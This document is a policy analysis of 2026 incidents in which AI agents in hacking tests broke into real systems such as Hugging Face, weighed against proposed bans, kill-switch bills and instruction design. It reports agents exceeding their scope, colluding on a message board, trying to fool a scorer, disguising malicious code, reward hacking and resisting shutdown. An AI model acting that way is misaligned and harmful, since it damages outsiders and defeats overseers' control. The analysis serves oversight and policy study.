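Other governments have written voluntary guidance, mainly for businesses and public bodies, which the October guidance treats as secondary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. In May, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting agents safely. Japan AISI, the counterpart of the British institute, has written a paper on responding to AI incidents.

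| Guidance | Actions it would limit | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October | Network connections outside an approved list, unplanned contact between agents, and copying of models | Whether to start or resume a run |
| Five countries, May | Broad access to sensitive data and critical systems | Approval of high-impact actions |
| Singapore | Use of tools and data that the task does not need | Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletion |
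| Japan | Abnormal behaviour, once someone detects it | Decisions about how to respond and how much of the system to suspend |

Singapore's framework comes closest to a set of action rules. It recommends that an organisation decide in advance where an agent must stop for approval, for example before an action that is hard to reverse, has legal consequences or is unusual for that agent. A user can also set a threshold, such as a maximum price. A company could turn these suggestions into a table like the one for the software maintenance agent, but it would still have to decide which actions belong in each row.

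The framework also warns that people come to trust an automated system too much and approve its requests without checking them properly. Yan's experiment supports that warning. Singapore recommends training for reviewers and checks on whether their oversight works.

The five-country guidance is more cautious about adopting agents, and advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's powers gradually. This would protect a hospital or a power company better than a rule that relies on the agent staying within its instructions. It is less useful to a developer deliberately testing a dangerous ability, which may explain why the American agencies wrote a second document for developers five months later.

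The Japanese paper assumes that incidents are inevitable. It argues that existing incident response methods fit AI poorly, because people may be unable to see why a system made a decision or to control it once it behaves abnormally. As a result, an organisation may not know how far the damage extends and may shut down far more than it needs to. The paper therefore proposes judging a system by its *observability*, or whether people can see what it is doing, and its *controllability*, or whether they can contain it.

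OpenAI's July test did poorly on both criteria. Staff did not see that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages, so they could not have stopped only the runs involved. Japan AISI does not present its paper as a list of best practices, and a company would have to work out for itself which controls meet the criteria.

### Broken promises and the standard of care

At the Senate hearing the day after the White House pledge, Senator Blumenthal objected that companies could abandon it. Krishnan reports that Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also thought voluntary measures inadequate to protect critical infrastructure and urged Congress to act faster. A company may keep its promise while an audit costs little, then break it when a competitor is about to release a better model. This would put companies that had kept their promises at a disadvantage.

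Londono raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break their public commitments. The commission already has power over deceptive practices, and could most easily prove a specific falsehood, such as a claim to have an outside auditor that did not exist. It would have more trouble proving that a promise of "robust" controls was false. A company that openly withdrew from the pledge would no longer be deceiving anyone about its future conduct.

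The October guidance may matter more in court than the pledge. It is voluntary and carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice, but National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably. National Law Review also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. Even without a new statute, an insurer could then ask about near misses before setting a premium, and a customer could require its supplier to report control incidents.

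In a negligence case, the guidance would help a claimant show that precautions such as a list of approved network addresses were known and practicable. It would also make it difficult for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent exploiting a badly configured server, because three federal agencies have told operators to expect this. A developer that had followed all ten practices could use the same document in its defence.

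A court would not have to accept the guidance as the standard of care, and much of it leaves room for argument. For example, operators should use an approved list of network addresses "where possible", so a company could claim that its test required wider access. The claimant would still have to overcome the other obstacles to a negligence claim, including the limits on recovering purely financial losses. The guidance will make it harder for a company whose agent escapes in 2027 to claim that it had no warning, but it came too late to be strong evidence about the tests in July, because a court would judge OpenAI by what a careful developer knew at that time.

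## Bans, and government powers to shut agents down

Voluntary guidance leaves each company to decide whether a test or product is too dangerous. Supporters of prohibition want governments to make some of these decisions in advance, because nobody could repair the worst harm afterwards. Senator Sanders told reporters in September 2026 that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). No company could compensate the victims of such an event, so liability might not deter developers from risking one.

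Another argument for a national ban is that it stops every company in the country at once, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders's office complained that developers had said they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI has since held back a model that fell short of its safety standards, but it could decide differently next time.

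### Actions, capabilities and systems

A law can forbid an action, a capability or a whole class of AI system. The choice affects how early the law applies.

| What the law forbids | When a company breaks it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An action, such as an agent attacking other people's systems by itself | When an agent attacks | Somebody is already a victim |
| A capability, such as being able to carry out such attacks | When the company trains a model that can do so | Defenders need the same skills |
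| A class of system, such as superintelligence | When a system passes the threshold | People disagree about where the threshold is |

OpenAI would have broken a ban on autonomous attacks in July, when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the ban applied regardless of the company's intent, it would close the gap in American hacking law. OpenAI would have broken a ban on models capable of such an intrusion earlier, as soon as it had trained one. But it was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, so a company might have to run a dangerous test to learn whether it had already broken the law. A ban on superintelligence would probably not have applied, because its sponsors think no company has built superintelligence yet.

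### International red lines

Campaigners use the term "red lines" for limits that no AI system should cross in any country. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed five of them at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive developers or regulators about these dangers.

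The line on cyberattacks is a capability ban, under which no AI system should be *able* to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Hugging Face's losses may not have been that serious, but agents with administrator access to several of its clusters could presumably have done far more damage than they did, so the models would probably have crossed the line. The line on power-seeking instead forbids actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence. Collecting strangers' credentials and taking over their servers would arguably count.

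The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but leaving them to choose the lines. One example from the organisers would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. That is narrower than the Beijing line, and it would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not release its agents and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Another example would prohibit systems that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of them.

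The main result so far has been promises by companies. At a summit in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, so these levels are not shared red lines.

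By early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it called for. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, urged him to seek an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A ban on hacking ability may be especially hard to negotiate, because many governments' intelligence agencies hack foreign networks and would have to give up a useful tool.

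### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek agreements to ban it elsewhere. They published a summary of their bill on 3 September and introduced the bill on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing models arguably fit that description. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency to Ban Artificial* reproduces the sponsors' later announcement, which defines superintelligence as a system that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, or that could destroy or disempower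 humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

Even the narrower definition is hard to apply. The announcement does not specify whether AI must exceed an average person or the best expert, or how to count domains. It is unclear, for instance, whether the Claude agent that ran an office shop was better or worse at the job than people are. The other test is whether a system could disempower humanity, which no regulator could safely test in full. Officials would have to infer the answer from tests of narrower abilities, such as hacking or deceiving people.

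The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

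### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

The bill also prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) counts six listed examples. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

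Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that companies already use, because its sponsors have described current AI in these terms. When they announced the bill, they said that models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and could automate research to build smarter AI.

Casar has replied to the broader charge by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. He has also said that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", so he seems to intend it to cover some existing models. That position is coherent, but it means the bill would do much more than ban a future technology. Developers would also have to guess which models the law covers, and they could go to prison if they guessed recklessly.

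Deciding whether a ban covers a model like GPT-5.6 Sol could be hard, because OpenAI's models attacked outside systems far less often when the company restored its product safeguards. A court would have to decide whether a model displays the ability to hack if safeguards usually stop it from hacking. If only the protected version counted, a company could make a legal model illegal by removing the safeguards for a test.

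Other critics object to the ban itself. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) warns that it would sacrifice lower costs for families as well as medical and scientific progress. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that the government should enforce existing law when an AI system hacks a network. That argument is weak for the incidents of 2026, because hacking law requires an intent that nobody at the companies appears to have had. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

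Some people who build these systems support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The bill had not become law by early December and faces the same 3 January deadline as the other bills. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, and Trump has said he will encourage superintelligence. Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. When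 an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

### Defensive research under a capability ban

The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct "unauthorized cyberattacks". But whether an attack is authorised depends on the target's owner, not the model, so removing an agent's ability to carry out unauthorised attacks would also remove its ability to do useful security work that owners have agreed to. Tsipursky's proposal to regulate an agent's authority instead of its capability would avoid this problem.

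Raus argues that a US ban would make American networks more vulnerable, because foreign developers such as China's DeepSeek would keep improving their models. Defenders could then face attacks from agents more capable than any they were allowed to study.

Supporters can answer that a ban could exempt some laboratories. Governments eradicated smallpox in the wild but still allow two high-security laboratories to keep the virus for research. Congress could similarly license a few organisations to study hacking agents and share any flaws they find with defenders. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls, which, if they worked, would reduce foreign attackers' advantage.

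But a research exemption would need strict conditions. The Hugging Face intrusion came from a test that OpenAI could have described as defensive research. If a licence had required only a sandbox and a legitimate purpose, OpenAI would probably have obtained one. Much of the protection would therefore come from the licence's rules on containment and inspection, and the ban would mainly give the government a way to impose them.

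### The AI Kill Switch Act

A shutdown law allows companies to build powerful agents only if the companies can stop them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced such a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The duties would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

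- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or runs a product that includes one.
- It offers the system to others through an online service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The duties would also not apply at first to a start-up with an equally powerful model but lower revenue, though the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year.

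DHS would require covered companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also consider requiring graduated measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might first slow the system down or restrict its computing power, then disable a dangerous capability, and suspend or shut down the whole system only if the risk justified it. It could also move customers that depended on the model, such as a hospital or power company, to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

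The government could order a company to act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
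- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last category has no minimum level of harm. It also seems to include some prompt injection attacks, since neither the developer nor the operator intended the attacker's goal. NIST, the NSA and CISA exclude these attacks from their definition of a control incident, but the broader definition makes sense for a government trying to stop an attack in progress.

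A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That might be soon enough to learn from the incident, but it is far too slow for an emergency order. The EU's code of practice sets much shorter deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches and disrupted infrastructure.

### Safeguards against misuse

A power to switch off widely used AI could be abused. A president might use it to threaten a company that had criticised the government, or to favour a competitor. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a similar fear that the agency Sanders and Casar propose could be politicised.

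Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary would have to explain it to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

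These safeguards mostly apply after the order takes effect. No judge would have to approve the order beforehand, a request for reconsideration would not suspend it, and the bill sets no expiry date. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Even an order that a court later overturned could be very costly for the company and its customers. Congress could reduce this danger by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

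Supporters can reply that the government already acts without a procedure designed for this purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, attributes the block to the models' hacking abilities and calls it an awkward use of an export law.

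The bill might not replace that improvised power, though, because the secretary could give orders only after an incident had occurred. The secretary could not act against a model that had alarming hacking abilities but had not yet done anything. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to models with insufficient guardrails, and one supporter describes a government power to act on a "credible risk", but the text uses that phrase for the measures that companies must be able to take. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would go further. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

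### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

The sponsors present their bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion, but its definitions exclude incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

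The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that it was still running a structured test. The bill does not define that term or require a structured test to take place in a controlled environment.

It is also uncertain whether the agents had an unintended *goal*. They broke into Hugging Face to find the hidden answers, which OpenAI wanted them to find, but they used means that OpenAI had not intended. The same problem would arise with the agent that used someone else's login to reach Census data, because looking up the data was presumably part of its task. Congress could fix both problems by covering any significant uninstructed action outside the test environment, while still letting companies provoke bad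 behaviour inside it.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, so he will be better placed to promote a revised version next year.

### What a shutdown can stop

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent needs new model output to choose each further step, so this would stop it from making new decisions. The claim is specific enough for an inspector to test by giving a halt order without warning and timing the result.

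The 35 seconds start when the shutdown order is given, however, and a person or monitoring system must first notice a reason to give it. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert about it. A switch would have helped only if staff had acted on an earlier sign, such as the package server's failure on 4 July. Supporters of a shutdown requirement can combine it with better detection, which is the aim of the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act. A company could also let its monitors halt a run automatically, although false alarms would then stop some legitimate work.

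Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, a halt order could have stopped it from using the credentials it collected, but would not have removed the package from the registry. Programs that an agent has started on other computers may also keep running. An effective response must also include revoking credentials and warning the owners of those computers.

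Semafor also objects that a clever model may resist shutdown by hiding its motives, disabling the switch or copying itself elsewhere, and reports that developers have caught models trying all three. A well-designed switch does not need the model's cooperation, because it cuts off the computers the model runs on. But in July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A switch controlled from that cluster might not have been safe from them, so the controls need to be on separate machines that agents cannot reach. The Kill Switch Act would treat sabotage of a shutdown as a reason for government action, but it leaves the engineering standards to DHS.

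The hardest limit on shutdown powers is that a developer can't stop copies of its model that other people run. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run it, even if the developer closes its own service. The Kill Switch Act requires DHS to consider how companies make weights available when it updates its definitions, but no definition would let a developer shut down those copies.

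Lieu argues that companies with closed weights already have agents that hack outsiders. In those cases, the company or a known customer runs the model, so the government has someone to give an order to. A shutdown law could therefore cover many of the most capable systems even if it missed others. For models with published weights, a government would have to act before release or find whoever was running each copy. Sanders and Casar would require federal approval before deployment, but that would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights online.

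## Whether clearer instructions would have prevented the incidents

Shutdown orders come after an agent has gone too far, but most other proposals assume that an agent will stay within a limit if the limit is clear enough. The 2026 incidents only partly support that assumption. OpenAI's agents had a clear instruction, and many recognised that they were breaking it. By contrast, AISI had not told its agents how to behave on the open internet, and Anthropic had given Claude false information about its surroundings.

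### AISI's missing instructions

The case for clearer instructions is strongest at AISI. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell its agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). It had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such an instruction. Out-Law quotes AISI's technical report as saying the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

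In the runs with a faulty prompt, stating the same limits more forcefully would not have helped, because the limits were wrong. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a configuration error had put the intended entry point out of bounds.

AISI also saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the right instructions. In the worst case, after someone publicly challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while replacing the malicious code with a new version. The agent acted as if it knew the open-source maintainer would object, and an agent that hides what it is doing probably does not need a written rule to tell it that others would disapprove.

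The agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it appears to have decided that the developers there were part of the exercise. If so, it may have thought it was deceiving people who had agreed to play a role. AISI calls the evidence mixed. An instruction that everyone on the internet was a real person outside the test would have directly addressed that mistake.

### Anthropic's false information

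Anthropic first described its incidents, in July, as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants. Its prompts described Claude as being in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden text. A model that believes this has little reason to treat anything it can reach as off limits. Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

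In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had studied the runs more closely and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, is the clearest example. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the responses it had received from other computers during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could tell that it was on the real internet, but it rarely used this ability once it had a plan.

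Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the website was reachable and the name matched. When researchers paused the run at various points and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. Without such questions, it raised the issue of who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays.

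The third model, the unreleased research model, stopped after recognising a real company's name. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

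### The limit that OpenAI's agents recognised

Unclear instructions explain much less of what happened at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that the ExploitGym instructions were clear. They allowed each agent to attack its target only through one specified weakness, and an agent that used another route would fail the task.

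Many agents understood that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few agents objected. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly.

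The instruction even contributed to the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden answers without solving their tasks. They did not simply submit those answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and check whether they had used the permitted weakness. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. The agents took the rule seriously, but they tried to get around it instead of stopping.

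METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material and warns that the model's classifications contain errors, so the exact counts are uncertain. But METR's researchers inspected individual passages of the agents' reasoning, and these show that some agents knowingly went beyond their task.

A better prompt might still have made agents less likely to take instructions from each other. Once agents reached the message board, other agents sent them requests and assignments, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. It could have told each agent that only the operator could change the scope of its task.

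### Impossible tasks and rewards for success

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to the tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Difficult tasks tend to take longer, so the figures do not separate the effects of difficulty and time.

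An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another route, but not why it would ignore an instruction against taking one. For that, OpenAI points to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A simple calculation shows how this can weaken a stated limit. Breaking the limit earns more on average when:

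*p* × *R* − *d* × *F* > *q* × *R*

Here *R* is the reward for a correct answer, *p* is the chance of getting one by a forbidden route, and *q* is the chance of getting one within the limits. The model loses *F* if the scorer detects that it took a forbidden route, which happens with probability *d*. If the task is impossible within the limits, *q* is zero. If the scorer also checks only the answer, *d* is zero too, and any forbidden route that sometimes works gets more reward on average than obeying. The model doesn't need to calculate this, because training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded. Since the instruction was in the prompt all along, the model learns that ignoring it carries no penalty.

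OpenAI found examples in its training records of agents being rewarded for cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website didn't allow this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI's review found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that probing of systems outside the task increased during at least one of them. OpenAI also notes that developers cannot just penalise every unexpected method, because users often want an agent to find a shortcut.

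Anthropic has tested part of this explanation. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which the task was impossible to complete honestly, and told each model that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. None of eight standard Claude models, including Opus 4.8, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. Both versions were given the same limit, so the difference came from training rather than the wording of the limit.

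The same explanation fits Anthropic's own incidents less well. Its researchers could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes they checked but did not become more common as training went on.

### Experiments that changed the instructions

The incidents alone cannot show how much instructions matter. The three organisations used different models and tasks and removed different protections, and none ran the same test with and without an explicit prohibition. Anthropic's later replays come closer to an experiment. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, added or changed some text, and let the model continue from there many times.

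| Model | What researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | Never stopped |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Acted in about 67% |
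| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23%, nearly always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted |

The results for Opus 4.7 support the case for clearer rules. Proof that the target was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified it as real. Telling the model that it lacked authorisation made a large difference, and a direct prohibition from the operator stopped it completely. Anthropic could have put such a prohibition in the original prompt.

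For Mythos 5, the timing of the reminder mattered as well as its content. The reminder said that only the systems, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The share of replays in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 55% when one turn separated the reminder from the action. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction. In the full run of 1,881 actions, the package went online after about 1,400. The replays did not test a rule that the model had read at the start, but they give little reason to expect that such a rule would still have had its full effect by then.

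More information did not reliably help Mythos 5 either. When it was given extra evidence that the internet was real just before it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

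These experiments have weaknesses. They start in the middle of a run, when the model may already have misbehaved, and in the longer replays another Claude model invented the responses from outside computers. AI systems also graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

Anthropic also built hacking exercises from scratch that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Stating the scope was therefore not enough to prevent harmful actions, but without a version that left the scope out, the exercises can't show whether it reduced them. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run,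 the model's output expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way, and this time the belief was correct.

Attacks fell sharply when OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its product safeguards, which included instructions encouraging models to stay within bounds. But OpenAI changed the surrounding software at the same time, so the fall does not show how much the instructions contributed.

Operators could set up software to repeat the scope before each risky action, instead of stating it once at the start. This would take little effort, but the replays do not show whether the reminder would still work after hundreds of repetitions.

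### From a legal rule to an agent's behaviour

A legal duty binds the company, which must then pass it on to its agents through prompts, software and training. Some developers have begun to write codes of behaviour for their models, which could help.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It asks models to be faithful to what people intend, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of that intent. This approach can cover conduct that nobody thought to prohibit, such as inventing identities to deceive a programmer. But many of the agents in July understood what OpenAI intended and carried on anyway. Describing that intent better would not have changed this unless training had also rewarded the models for respecting it.

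In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promises to do this by scoring alignment throughout reinforcement learning and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. That would raise both *d* and *F* in the calculation above. But the American guidance of October warns that a poorly designed correction can teach a model to hide its behaviour, and the July agents were already trying to deceive a scorer.

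Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September, deals more directly with impossible tasks and would require a model to fail a task rather than break a rule. Two of Anthropic's findings support this idea. When researchers told the unreleased research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it, and it went on to break into other people's systems. Such a rule therefore also requires software that lets the model give up.

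A rule against breaking rules may make models give up too easily. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, it classed 18.6% as manufactured excuses to give up, in which the model reasoned its way to calling a task impossible. Such a rule also does nothing if the model wrongly concludes that no rule applies. In Anthropic's tests, one model argued that publishing a package to a registry was not really "attacking" the registry. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

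Some legal scholars would go further and have developers build "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse to break the law even if their operator tells them to. This would protect outsiders whose interests neither the operator's instructions nor the developer's code covers. For example, an agent would refuse to enter a competitor's network even if its operator had listed that network as a permitted target.

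The objection to telling agents to obey the law is that they would have to interpret laws that people often disagree about and that differ between countries. Hacking law is particularly hard to apply because it usually depends on what the intruder knows. Mythos 5 maintained that the package registry was simulated, and Opus 4.7 thought that it had authorisation, so each could have concluded that it was obeying the law.

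Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by training agents not to enter a system unless they can identify who authorised them to do so, which is a stricter rule than the statute. The rule resembles the question that made Opus 4.7 concede its mistake every time. But an agent that admits a mistake may still continue. When researchers asked the unreleased research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A law that required agents to follow legal rules would therefore have to include tests of what they do during long and difficult tasks, because their answers to questions about the rules do not reliably predict their behaviour.

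## Whether breaches can be detected, traced and punished

A penalty influences a company only if the company expects to pay it. Somebody has to notice the breach, trace it to an operator and prove that the agent crossed a limit, and then a court or regulator has to act. The chance that a breach leads to a penalty is therefore a product:

*P* = *n* × *t* × *c* × *s*

*n* is the chance that somebody notices the breach. Provided the earlier steps have succeeded, *t* is the chance that investigators trace the breach, *c* the chance that they prove the agent crossed a limit, and *s* the chance that they secure a penalty. If each were 70%, only about 24% of breaches would lead to a penalty. A company that saved $1 million for every breach it failed to prevent would then profit on average unless the penalty was above about $4.2 million. The 70% is an illustration, but the incidents of 2026 provide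 evidence about how people discover breaches and how investigators trace them.

### Noticing a breach

Hugging Face found the intruder in its systems within days. A combination of signals stood out in its security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts. Staff then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

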